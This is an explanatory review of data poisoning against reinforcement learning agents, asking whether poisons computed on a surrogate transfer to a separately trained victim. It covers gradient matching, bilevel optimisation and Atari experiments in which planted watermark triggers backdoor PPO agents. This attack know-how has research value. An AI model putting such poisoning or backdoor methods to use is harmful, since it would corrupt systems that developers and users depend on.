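# Whether data poisons made for one reinforcement learning agent work on another

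## How reinforcement learning agents are poisoned and what the attacker may know

In data poisoning, an attacker changes some of the data a machine learning system learns from so that training produces the behaviour the attacker wants. In reinforcement learning, the system under attack is an agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take.

Researchers call the agent that trains on the altered data the victim. An attacker who can read the victim's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can calculate very small changes to the data that push them in a chosen direction. Without that access, an attacker may calculate the changes on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker owns, and hope that the poison transfers, meaning that it has its intended effect on the separately trained victim. Other poisons do not need this calculation because they change the task that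 the victim learns.

### A five-square game

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the basic ideas with a game small enough to work through by hand. An agent moves up or down a column of five squares, and the game ends when it reaches the top or bottom square. The three squares in between are labelled S1, S2 and S3, from top to bottom. Stepping onto the bottom square earns 1 point, and every other move earns nothing.

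The squares are the states of the game, the moves are its actions and the points are its rewards. The environment dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows an action. The states, actions, rewards, dynamics and a discount factor γ form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

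A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value function, V(s), is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always moves down can expect a return of 1 from S3, 0.9 from S2 and 0.81 from S1. If it moves up from S2 and then turns back, it can expect 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), so the advantage of moving up from S2 is about 0.73 − 0.9 = −0.17.

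This game has only six Q-values, so a table can hold them. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. Training computes a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's targets. The gradient of that loss gives the direction in which to shift the network's parameters. A poison fitted to the victim's parameters works by distorting this gradient.

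### How long training data stays in use

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), learns on-policy, meaning it uses only data from the current or a very recent version of the policy. In each round, several copies of the current policy play for a fixed number of steps and record their states, actions and rewards. The algorithm estimates the advantage A of each recorded action and computes a loss. It makes several passes over the batch in small portions, updating the network after each portion. Then it discards the batch and plays again with the updated policy.

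The loss favours actions that turned out better than expected, but only up to a limit. If ρ is the new policy's probability of a recorded action divided by the old policy's, PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where the clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, the setting that did best in the original tests. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 1.2 times as likely, the batch gives no reason to raise its probability further. Without the limit, repeated passes over one batch can ruin a policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, with random play scored at 0 and the best result at 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it.

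*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) considers an attacker who can alter data after it is recorded and before the learner uses it. In round k, the policy πₖ produces a batch Oₖ. The attacker may replace it with an altered batch Õₖ, from which the learner computes its next policy, πₖ₊₁ = f(πₖ, Õₖ), where f is the learning algorithm. The attacker cannot plan the whole poison in advance, because later batches will come from policies that do not exist yet. Each altered update also changes which states the agent visits next.

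Poisoning is also harder because the agent keeps each batch of training data only briefly. In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) attacked PPO agents on Atari games by reading the victim's parameters. They point out that poison made under an obsolete policy stops influencing training once the algorithm discards the old samples, so their attacker has to keep making new poison for the current parameters.

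Q-learning can reuse old data. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where η is the step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Murphy traces this through the five-square game with η = 1 and a table of zeros. In the first episode the agent wanders until it steps from S3 onto the bottom square, which sets Q(S3, down) to 1. In the second it passes from S2 to S3, and Q(S2, down) becomes 0.9. In the third Q(S1, down) becomes 0.81. Nothing in the update depends on which policy produced the record, so records from old policies, or from another system altogether, will do.

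The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. It stores each record (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and draws random samples from the buffer for every update. It takes the maximum in the formula from a frozen earlier copy of the network, because training can become unstable when the targets shift with every update. The agent can use a false record from the buffer in many updates, but the network's parameters change between them, so each update applies the poison to a different network from the one the attacker fitted it to.

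PPO and DQN in their usual form learn online, from data that the agent gathers as it trains. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, and the threat is a malicious data provider. In the scenario of *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), developers train on experience that anyone may share, and the attacker alters part of the dataset. The attacker can train an agent beforehand to make estimates, but can't adjust the poison once the developer starts training. The poison therefore has to work on whatever network the developer starts from and last through the whole of training.

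### Poisoning, test-time attacks and the attacker's aim

A test-time attack, or evasion attack, changes what a trained agent sees but not its policy. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) altered the screens that trained Atari agents received. They calculated the alterations on stand-in models that had learned related tasks, and the agents' performance fell significantly. Results like this do not settle whether poisons transfer, because a poison has to steer a series of updates to a changing network, whereas an altered screen has to mislead a finished network at the moment it appears.

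A data poisoner can influence only the stream of data, whereas in model poisoning, as *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) defines it, the attacker alters the learned model's parameters directly.

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the victim's overall performance, while targeted poisoning aims to produce a chosen action, policy or prediction. In the five-square game, an untargeted attacker can record 0 for every step onto the bottom square, so that all the Q-values stay at zero and the agent learns nothing. A targeted attacker who wants the agent to move up from S1 but play normally everywhere else can record a false reward of 0.9 for stepping onto the top square. Moving up from S1 is then worth 0.9, against 0.81 for moving down. Moving down is still better from S2, by 0.9 to 0.81, and from S3, by 1 to 0.81. Any false reward between 0.81 and 1 would have the same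 effect.

Whether targeted or untargeted poisoning is harder depends on how narrow the target is. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted poisoning usually harder than teaching the agent a complete policy the attacker already has, when the attacker does not know the environment, because the attacker must first find out what the worst behaviour is and then teach it. Foley and colleagues want to cause one wrong action in one chosen situation. They find it difficult to do this without affecting the rest of the agent's play, since heavy changes to the data can wreck training as a whole.

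Limits on the size of a poison keep it inconspicuous. The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any input value. In image experiments, ε is usually written as a fraction of 255, the range of a colour value, so ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data the attacker changes.

### What the attacker can change

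Sun and colleagues illustrate the possible attacks with a recommender system, in which the user is the state, the recommended item is the action and a click is the reward. An attacker can falsify the observation by raising a teenager's recorded age, falsify the reward by faking or blocking a click, or change the action by adding an extra item to the list of recommendations.

An attacker can corrupt an agent's actions without altering the stored data. If a self-driving agent chooses to steer 90 degrees and an outside force turns the wheel to 100, the agent attributes the result to steering 90 degrees. The same paper shows that relabelling an action in the stored data produces the same false record as diverting the action while the agent carries it out. However, the learner can easily detect the relabelling because it chose the action itself.

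An attacker may also be able to change the environment. If a mouse's training maze contains a second piece of cheese that is removed after training, the mouse will still look for it. Sun and colleagues rate such changes as more powerful than edits to the observed data and harder to defend against. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) achieves part of this effect by changing only the data. Its attacker changes rewards and replaces some recorded next states with others that the same action could have produced, so the victim learns false dynamics. In the five-square game, where every move has exactly one outcome, this attacker could change only the rewards.

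By contrast, the attacker in Foley and colleagues' experiments makes only tiny changes to observations and does not change rewards or actions. Such weak access is easier to imagine in practice, but it requires more knowledge, since the attacker has to work out which tiny changes will affect the victim.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can read the victim's parameters and compute gradients through them. A grey-box attacker knows things about the victim such as its architecture (the layout of its network) or its learning algorithm, but not its parameters. "Black-box" has no settled meaning in work on reinforcement learning, as the table shows. In the table, "not needed" marks knowledge that the attack does not use.

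| Attacker | Parameters | Architecture | Learning algorithm | Environment dynamics | Sight of the victim's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, "omniscient" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, "white-box" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, "black-box" | No | Not stated | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, "tapping" | No | No | No | No | Yes |
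| Foley and colleagues, "white-box" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Foley and colleagues, "black-box" | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not needed | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues, "black-box" | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Only which next states are possible | Yes |

The black-box attacker in Sun and colleagues' algorithm cannot read the policy's parameters, but knows the victim's learning algorithm and sees every batch. Their appendix instead describes the counterpart of a black-box attacker as a "tapping" attacker, who knows only the observations. A tapping attacker could not run their method, which requires knowing the learning algorithm to predict the victim's next policy.

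Li and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker does not know the environment's transition probabilities. The attacker also does not need to know the victim's learning algorithm. It must know which next states are possible for every state and action, but Li and colleagues expect that an attacker could collect that list by watching the agent play. They class Foley and colleagues' attack as white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the environment's dynamics. That attack is white-box, but because it computes gradients through the victim's parameters, which does not require transition probabilities.

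Outside reinforcement learning, "black-box" has a stricter meaning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, defines a black-box attacker as one with no direct access to the victim's architecture, parameters or training data, and a grey-box attacker as one with partial knowledge. By these definitions, the black-box attacker of Sun and colleagues is grey-box. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) classes their attack and that of Li and colleagues as "dynamics-agnostic", a label that at least specifies what neither attacker knows. It is safest to use "black-box" to mean only that the attacker cannot read the victim's parameters, and to state what else the attacker knows in each experiment.

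### Poisoning without the victim's parameters

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's parameters can use a surrogate, computing the poison as if the surrogate were the victim and then putting the result into the victim's data. How closely the surrogate resembles the victim depends on what the attacker knows. Foley and colleagues consider a separate agent, or an ensemble of agents, that the attacker can inspect. In Sun and colleagues' work, the attacker instead maintains an imitation of the victim, updating it with the same algorithm on the same batches. Inkawhich and colleagues object that training a surrogate agent normally requires unlimited access to the environment, which they find unrealistic. Imitation avoids that requirement, but the attacker must be able to see the victim's data at all times.

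The alternative is a poison that does not depend on any agent's parameters, such as the false reward of 0.9 in the five-square game. This reward works on an agent that uses a table, and it would work on any network that learns the game properly, whatever its starting weights, because moving up from S1 is the best move in the altered game. An attacker can use the same principle to plant a backdoor trigger, a pattern in the input that sets off behaviour learned from poisoned data, by rewarding the chosen action whenever the pattern appears. Such attacks work only if the attacker can falsify rewards or outcomes. Foley and colleagues also criticise earlier targeted attacks, which altered states, actions and rewards, for leaving data that looked noticeably different from clean data.

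The doubt about transfer concerns poisons that an attacker computes from one agent's gradients. These poisons are tiny changes with no meaning in the game, and they may not work on another agent that began from different random weights and may have reached a different stage of training. Sun and colleagues write that adversarial attacks usually transfer, and their imitation-based attack did lower its victims' rewards, though by less than the white-box version. Foley and colleagues tried their poisons on a second agent, and they did not work. Whether these findings conflict depends on how closely each surrogate matched its victim and how much each poison relied on the victim's exact parameters.

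## Theory: when a poison made for one model works on another

Most of the theory of transfer comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of examples labeled with the correct answers. The theory describes a poison as the solution to an optimization problem and predicts how much of its effect remains when the attacker has solved that problem for a model other than the victim.

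### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and δ for the attacker's changes to the training data. L_train is the loss on the training data, poison included, and L_clean is the loss on clean examples that the attacker has set aside. An untargeted attacker wants to choose δ to

maximize L_clean(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimizes L_train(θ, δ).

Researchers call this a bilevel, or two-level, problem. The attacker chooses δ at the outer level, and the victim's training finds θ* at the inner level. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) use this form for untargeted poisoning in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. A targeted attacker would instead minimize the loss on one chosen example labeled with the wrong answer.

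A test-time attack has only the outer level. The parameters are fixed, so one backward pass through the network shows how each input value affects the loss. A poisoner needs the same information about the training data, but L_clean does not contain the poison. The poison affects L_clean only by changing θ*, so by the chain rule

dL_clean/dδ = (dθ*/dδ)ᵀ ∇L_clean(θ*).

The attacker therefore has to differentiate through training to find dθ*/dδ, the effect of the poison on the final parameters.

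For simple models there is a formula. At the minimum of L_train, its gradient with respect to θ is zero, and it must stay zero when δ changes slightly. It follows that

dθ*/dδ = −H⁻¹B,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_train with respect to θ, and B gives the rate at which the gradient of L_train changes with δ. Take a model with one parameter that learns the average of ten numbers by minimizing half the sum of its squared distances from them. If the attacker can change one of the numbers, H = 10 and B = −1, so dθ*/dδ = 0.1. Raising that number by 1 raises the average by 0.1.

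The Hessian of a neural network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, and training does not lead to a single minimum that the formula could describe. An attacker can instead trace the effect of the poison backwards through the steps of training, but this takes a lot of computation. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, used only two training steps and averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate that the attack required nearly 8,900 passes through the training data. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses handwritten digits to test a less computationally intensive approximation of the gradient on the same two-level problem.

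Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, made the exact calculation practical for large networks by saving a few snapshots of training and re-running the stretches between them as needed. But the exact gradients of ordinary training were of little use and often infinite. The trained network does not depend smoothly on the data, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. The researchers changed the training procedure to make it smoother, for example by dividing the output of the last layer by 10.

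They then poisoned 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The accuracy of the smoothed network fell from 92% to 78%. The same poisons lowered the accuracy of a network without the smoothing changes from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 70% of the damage transferred. The attacker had two advantages that a maker of tiny poisons lacks. The poisoned images could be any valid images, however different from the originals. Each step of the calculation used a new network with random starting weights, so the poison did not depend on any one network.

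### How much of the effect transfers

Demontis and colleagues derive their main result for test-time attacks and then extend it to poisoning. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the same gradient for the surrogate. If the attacker adds a small change δ to the input, the victim's loss rises by approximately δ · g. This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear.

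Suppose that the attacker may make any change whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most ε. This is a limit on the change as a whole, unlike the usual perturbation bound, which limits each value separately. A white-box attacker does best by moving straight along g. The change is then εg/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. An attacker with a surrogate moves along ĝ instead. The change is εĝ/‖ĝ‖, and the victim's loss rises by ε(ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖. Dividing the second gain by the first gives

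black-box gain / white-box gain = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖‖g‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

For example, if the victim's gradient has length 2 and ε is 0.5, the white-box gain is 1.0. If the cosine is 0.1, an attacker using the surrogate gains only 0.1, and if it is negative, the attack lowers the victim's loss.

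For poisoning, L_clean replaces the loss on the altered input, and g becomes dL_clean/dδ, the gradient taken through the victim's entire training. The rest of the derivation is unchanged. Both gradients have one entry for each value the attacker can change in the training data, so the cosine between them can be computed even when the models have different architectures.

Agents that play Atari games commonly receive four successive screens of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 values. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.005, positive or negative. If two agents' gradients were equally unrelated, a white-box gain of 1.0 would shrink to about 0.005. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because the gradients of two agents that have learned the same game may well be more alike than two random directions.

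When the limit applies to each value separately, as in most work on images, a white-box attacker changes every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The ratio of the gains then depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with each value weighted by the size of the victim's gradient there. If they agree on 55% of the total weight and disagree on 45%, the ratio is 0.1. The white-box gain can be large even when ε is tiny. If a gradient of length 2 is spread evenly over 28,224 values between 0 and 1, changing each value by 1/255 raises the loss by about 1.3, although each value adds less than 0.00005.

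*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) directly tests how the angle between two models' input gradients affects the transfer of test-time attacks. The researchers trained 16 pairs of small digit-recognition networks, eight to have parallel input gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

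Yet attacks can transfer between networks whose gradients are almost perpendicular. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that altered images transferred between networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even though the cosines between the networks' input gradients were close to 0. One possible explanation is that the cosine gives only the share of the white-box gain that remains after transfer, and a small share may be enough if the white-box gain is far more than the attacker needs. Another is that the changes to the images were too large for the first-order approximation to hold.

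That approximation is harder to justify for poisoning than for test-time attacks. It holds for very small changes, and for larger ones if the loss has little curvature. In poisoning, the relevant loss is that of the fully trained victim as a function of its training data, and Engstrom and colleagues found that this function is very rough for ordinary networks. So for deep networks, the cosine result is more useful for understanding what helps transfer than for predicting how much damage a poison will do.

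### Which surrogates work best

One of the two other factors Demontis and colleagues identify is the size of the victim's gradient. The black-box gain is ε‖g‖ times the cosine, so a victim with large gradients is easier to damage with any surrogate. Regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple, tends to make these gradients smaller.

The other factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss, or how much the loss at a given point changes when the surrogate learns from a different sample of similar data. If it changes a lot, the attacker may find a poison that works only because of chance features of one sample. Both factors can be used to rank models only within the same learning algorithm, such as a strongly regularized classifier and a weakly regularized one of the same type.

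To test the theory on poisoning, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The training set had 500 images, and the attacker added up to 125 poisoned ones. Their black-box attacker knows the input format but not the victim's training data or type of classifier, and cannot query the victim. It trains a surrogate on similar data instead. The surrogates were linear support vector machines (SVMs), SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each in a simple, strongly regularized version and a complex, weakly regularized one. The victims also included random forests, which combine many decision trees, and neural networks.

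The white-box attacks harmed complex victims more than simple victims of the same type, as the theory predicts. In the transfer attacks, the best surrogates usually matched the victim's complexity, except that poisons made with simple logistic and ridge surrogates transferred better to linear classifiers in general. The cosine between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients correlated with the ratio of the victim's error under the transferred poison to its error under a white-box attack.

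Some of these ratios were greater than 1, meaning the poison made on a surrogate did more damage than the one made on the victim. The first-order result cannot account for this, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's search, which raises the loss step by step and can get stuck at a low local maximum. A smoother surrogate may lead the search to a higher one.

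The variability of the surrogate's loss mattered less than the cosine, and among the SVMs, poisons made with more variable surrogates transferred better. For test-time attacks, by contrast, simple surrogates were generally best. Random forests resisted poisoning well, and so did neural networks when the poisons came from simple linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd examples without changing their predictions elsewhere.

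They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, training classifiers on 300 images to tell one famous person from five others. The main findings were the same, but they found no significant difference between the average results of simple and complex surrogates, which they attribute to the small training sets.

They advise an attacker to find out how strongly the victim is regularized and train a surrogate to match. An attacker who cannot do that can try not to depend on a single surrogate. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), on recommender systems, calls it "precarious" to assume that a poison made for one fixed surrogate will work on other models. Its method repeatedly looks for the model on which the current poison works worst and improves the poison against that model.

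These experiments leave out the effect of random starting weights, which is an important source of difference in deep reinforcement learning. Two neural networks with the same architecture and data can end up with very different parameters if they start from different weights, while training an SVM, a logistic classifier or a ridge classifier leads to essentially the same solution from any starting point. Demontis and colleagues used neural networks only as victims because making this kind of poison on a neural network was then an open problem.

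### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues avoid differentiating through training. Their attacker wants the victim to misclassify one particular image, the target. Training on the target with the wrong label would teach the victim this mistake directly, but the attacker can only make small changes to other, correctly labelled images. The attacker therefore changes these images so that they produce nearly the same gradient as the mislabelled target would.

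Let L_adv be the adversarial loss, the loss on the target with the attacker's label. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data, holds its parameters θ fixed and adjusts the poisoned images to minimize

1 − cos(∇L_adv(θ), Σ∇ℓᵢ(θ, δᵢ)).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on poisoned image i, δᵢ is the change to that image, the sum runs over all poisoned images, and the gradients are with respect to θ. The calculation needs only the poisoned images and one trained network. Poisons made this way often worked on newly trained image classifiers, and Foley and colleagues adapted the method to Atari agents.

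Geiping and colleagues match only the direction of the gradients because their lengths vary greatly during training, though they found that matching length as well could work better for small, thin networks. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) criticizes using only cosine similarity, which measures direction, because longer gradients change the parameters more. A mislabelled target has a long gradient, and matching its direction does not ensure that the poisons' gradient is as long. The paper's method also uses the distance between the gradients.

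A proposition in *Witches' Brew* explains why matching can work. Suppose the victim trains by gradient descent, so that θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ∇L_train(θₖ), where ηₖ is the step size. Let M limit how quickly the gradient of L_adv can change, and let γₖ be the angle between the adversarial gradient ∇L_adv and the training gradient ∇L_train at step k. Then

L_adv(θₖ₊₁) ≤ L_adv(θₖ) − ηₖ‖∇L_train‖‖∇L_adv‖cos γₖ + ηₖ²M‖∇L_train‖².

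The second term on the right is the attacker's progress if the adversarial loss were a straight slope. The third is the most that curvature can take away. The adversarial loss therefore falls whenever

ηₖM < cos γₖ · ‖∇L_adv‖/‖∇L_train‖.

The main text of *Witches' Brew* inverts the ratio of lengths, but the proof in its appendix gives the ratio as written here. If M is 10, the cosine is 0.1, and the two gradients have equal length, any step size below 0.01 lowers the adversarial loss. If the training gradient is instead five times as long, the step size must be below 0.002. If the cosine is zero or negative, no step size satisfies the condition.

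The proposition also covers training as a whole. If the steps meet the condition with some fixed margin, and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero, so training approaches a point where that loss is flat. This does not guarantee that the attack succeeds, because the loss could still be high there, with the victim classifying the target correctly.

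Geiping and colleagues say their strongest assumption is that the adversarial and training gradients stay aligned. The attacker matches gradients only at the θ of a fully trained clean network, while the victim starts from its own random weights and passes through many other values of θ. The proposition also concerns the gradient over the whole training set, but the attacker matches only the gradient of the poisoned images, which may be only 1% of that set.

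Some evidence from image classification suggests that alignment can last. Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and measured the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of each training batch. The cosine was positive early in training with or without poison, but later stayed positive only in the poisoned run. In the clean run, normal training then worked against the attacker's goal.

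A poison might also work at parameters for which the attacker did not design it. With no limit on changes to the image, the attacker could make a poisoned image an exact copy of the target, and the poison and target gradients would then match at every θ. Loosening the perturbation bound therefore lets the poison depend less on one network's parameters, while a tight bound leaves only small patterns whose effect may be specific to that network.

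The cosine in Demontis and colleagues' result compares the gradients of two models, with one entry per input value, and estimates how much of a poison's effect transfers. The cosine in gradient matching instead compares the poison's gradient with the target's inside one model, with one entry per parameter. It shows whether a training step on the poison would also serve the attacker in that model. A poison can reach a matching cosine of 0.9 on the surrogate and 0 on the victim, so a good match on the surrogate is not evidence of transfer. To check for transfer, a researcher with access to both models would have to recalculate the matching cosine at the victim's parameters.

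### What changes in reinforcement learning

Both arguments assume that the training data exist before training starts and do not depend on what the victim learns. Sun and colleagues list three ways online reinforcement learning is harder to poison.

The attacker has to poison each batch of data before the later ones exist, even though the best poison is the one that works best in the long run. Each action also affects which states come next. In Sun and colleagues' example, an attacker who wants to lower an agent's total reward lures it into choosing an action that gives less immediate reward than another. That action eventually leads to a state with a much higher reward, so the attack helps the agent. Predicting such consequences requires knowing the environment's dynamics, which the attacker usually doesn't.

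Sun and colleagues write the attacker's full task as a sequence of two-level problems. In each round, the attacker minimizes a weighted sum of losses over that round and all later ones. The attacker can poison only a limited number of rounds, so it must also choose which ones. Sun and colleagues consider the full problem too hard to solve directly, so they replace it with a greedy version in which the attacker poisons the current batch to make the next policy as bad as possible. The greedy solution always satisfies the full problem's constraints, but it may not be the best one.

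The dependence on the victim's actions also complicates the gradient in Demontis and colleagues' result. A poison in supervised learning changes only the parameters, but in online reinforcement learning it also changes the data that the victim collects next, and those data change the parameters again. The gradient through training needs an extra term for this feedback, and the attacker cannot calculate that term exactly without knowing the dynamics. One could still define a cosine between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients, but it would be very hard to measure.

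Online learning alone does not cause this problem. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers*, attacked simulated radio receivers that keep retraining on pilot signals, known symbols that the transmitter sends so that the receiver can adjust to changing conditions. The attacker knew nothing about the receiver's model and made the poison on a surrogate, but still significantly worsened the performance of several kinds of receiver. Unlike the data an agent gets while playing a game, however, the pattern of pilot signals is fixed, so the attacker could collect examples in advance, and nothing the receiver learned affected which pilots came next.

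Offline reinforcement learning avoids the feedback because its dataset is fixed, but the loss can still change during training. In Q-learning, the targets depend on the current Q-values, so the same record produces a different error once those values change.

The loss changes even more in on-policy learning. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a reinforcement learning tutorial, warns that the "loss" in policy-gradient methods is not a loss function in the usual sense, because the data distribution depends on the parameters. In PPO, a policy-gradient method, the advantages and the old policy in the loss also change from round to round. A poison that matched the adversarial gradient in one round may therefore not match it in the next.

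The argument for gradient matching still partly holds. The adversarial loss function can stay the same throughout training, for example as a measure of how unlikely the agent is to take the attacker's chosen action in one particular state. Any small enough step in a direction aligned with the downward slope of that function will still reduce the loss. A white-box attacker can keep producing such steps by remaking the poison in every round, but an attacker with a surrogate has to do so without seeing the victim's current parameters.

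Making the poison more like the target also helps less in Foley and colleagues' attack than in image classification, where a copy of the target with the attacker's label teaches any network the mistake. Their attacker cannot change actions or rewards, so a copy of the target state would teach the chosen action only if the agent had happened to take that action in the altered record and the algorithm had given it a positive advantage. Otherwise, the copy could teach the agent to take a different action or to avoid the chosen one.

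## The direct test: Atari poisons tried on a second agent

The most direct evidence on whether gradient-based poisons transfer between reinforcement learning agents is a small test in which Foley and colleagues computed poisons on one Atari agent and used them on another. None of the poisons had the intended effect. The test fills one table near the end of their NeurIPS 2021 workshop paper, under the heading "Ongoing Work". Most of the paper concerns an attacker who can read the victim's parameters, and those experiments show how well the method works when the poison does not have to transfer.

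### How the attacker makes the poison

The victims are PPO agents from stable-baselines, a public library of reinforcement learning programs. The attacker chooses a target state and the action it wants the agent to take there, then alters some of the screens in the training data. Each pixel can change by at most ε, which is set to 1 or 8 steps out of 255.

The adversarial loss is −log π(a|s), where s is the target state and a is the attacker's chosen action. An agent that takes this action 0.1% of the time has a loss of 6.9, while one that takes it 92.5% of the time has a loss of 0.08. The attacker lowers this loss by gradient matching, remaking the poison as the victim's parameters change.

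The attack relies on the agent using one network for every screen. When PPO makes an action more likely on one screen, the new parameters also slightly change the action probabilities on all the others. The attacker looks for pixel changes that alter these side effects so that an update that teaches the agent to play well also makes the attacker's chosen action more likely in the target state.

The attacker finds the pixel changes with signed projected gradient descent. For each pixel value, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it would improve the match, moves it one step in that direction and cuts back any change that exceeds ε. The number of steps equals ε, so the attacker takes one step when ε is 1 and eight when ε is 8, then keeps the version with the best match. A larger ε therefore allows both a longer search and larger changes, and the experiments do not separate the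 two effects.

### Results when the attacker can read the victim's parameters

In one set of experiments, the target state was a single screen that the agent did not encounter during training. Foley and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that drives well everywhere except on one road.

They began with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The only four actions are moving left, moving right, staying still and "fire", which starts the game. Unpoisoned agents chose all four about equally often in the target state, which suggests the choice made little difference there. Changes of at most 1/255 were enough to induce whichever action the attacker wanted, without lowering the agents' overall performance. These results are averages over ten agents per action.

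Seaquest, a submarine game, is harder to attack. It has 18 actions, and the choice of action in the target state seems to matter, since unpoisoned agents moved up and right while firing 72% of the time there. The attacker poisoned 25% of the data and tried to induce four other actions, three of which were very different from the agents' usual one. The table gives averages over ten agents for each action. Unpoisoned agents scored 1,696 points per game.

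| Desired action | Probability at ε = 1/255 | Score at ε = 1/255 | Probability at ε = 8/255 | Score at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77.4% | 1,126 | 92.5% | 948 |
| Down | 30.1% | 951 | 65.6% | 858 |
| Up-right | 76.3% | 1,979 | 88.0% | 2,139 |
| Down-left | 78.6% | 927 | 85.3% | 842 |

Without poison, the agents in the target state chose "left" 0.10% of the time, "down" 0.05% and "up-right" 6.14%, so even the weakest result in the table is a large change. Foley and colleagues write that most of the Seaquest attacks needed the larger perturbation bound. Yet at the smaller bound, three of the four desired actions had a probability above 75%, and only "down" was far below that.

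The attacks that induced left, down and down-left reduced the agents' scores by 34 to 45% at the smaller bound and by 44 to 50% at the larger one. A developer who knew what a clean agent should score might notice such a loss, even if the altered screens looked normal. The agents that learned to move up-right scored higher than clean agents. Foley and colleagues suggest that moving up-right with or without firing makes little difference to the game, which would explain why this attack did no harm. It doesn't explain the higher scores, but those could be due to chance, since we have no measure of how much scores varied between agents.

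In the other set of experiments, the attacker used a backdoor trigger to make the agent take a chosen action whenever the trigger appeared on screen. The trigger was a translucent watermark of vertical lines that covered a quarter of the screen. In Breakout, with 5% of the data poisoned and ε = 8/255, the agents took the chosen action 97.2% to 99.5% of the time, averaged over four agents per action and 1,024 screens. Their average scores ranged from 192 to 236, which Foley and colleagues describe as only a minor drop.

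The watermark also worked in Seaquest, but the agents lost more of their score the further the chosen action was from the one they preferred. They still played reasonably well when no watermark appeared.

### The poisons on a second agent

For the transfer test, Foley and colleagues returned to Breakout, the easier game, and computed the poisons from the gradients of a separate agent. They altered all of the victim's training data, changing each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255. The successful watermark attack on Breakout used the same limit but altered only 5% of the data.

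The table shows the results next to those of the watermark attack. The comparison is imperfect because the paper does not state whether the transfer test used a watermark or a single target state.

| Desired action | Probability of the desired action, poison made on the victim (5% of data) | Probability of the desired action, poison made on another agent (100% of data) | What the second victim did instead |
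|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 98.2% | 0.0% | Fire, 100% |
| Fire | 98.1% | 0.0% | Left, 100% |
| Right | 97.2% | 0.0% | Stay still, 100% |
| Left | 99.5% | 0.0% | Right, 100% |

In every case, the desired action had a probability of 0% and another action had 100%. Too little poison is unlikely to be the reason, since the attacker could alter every screen the victim learned from.

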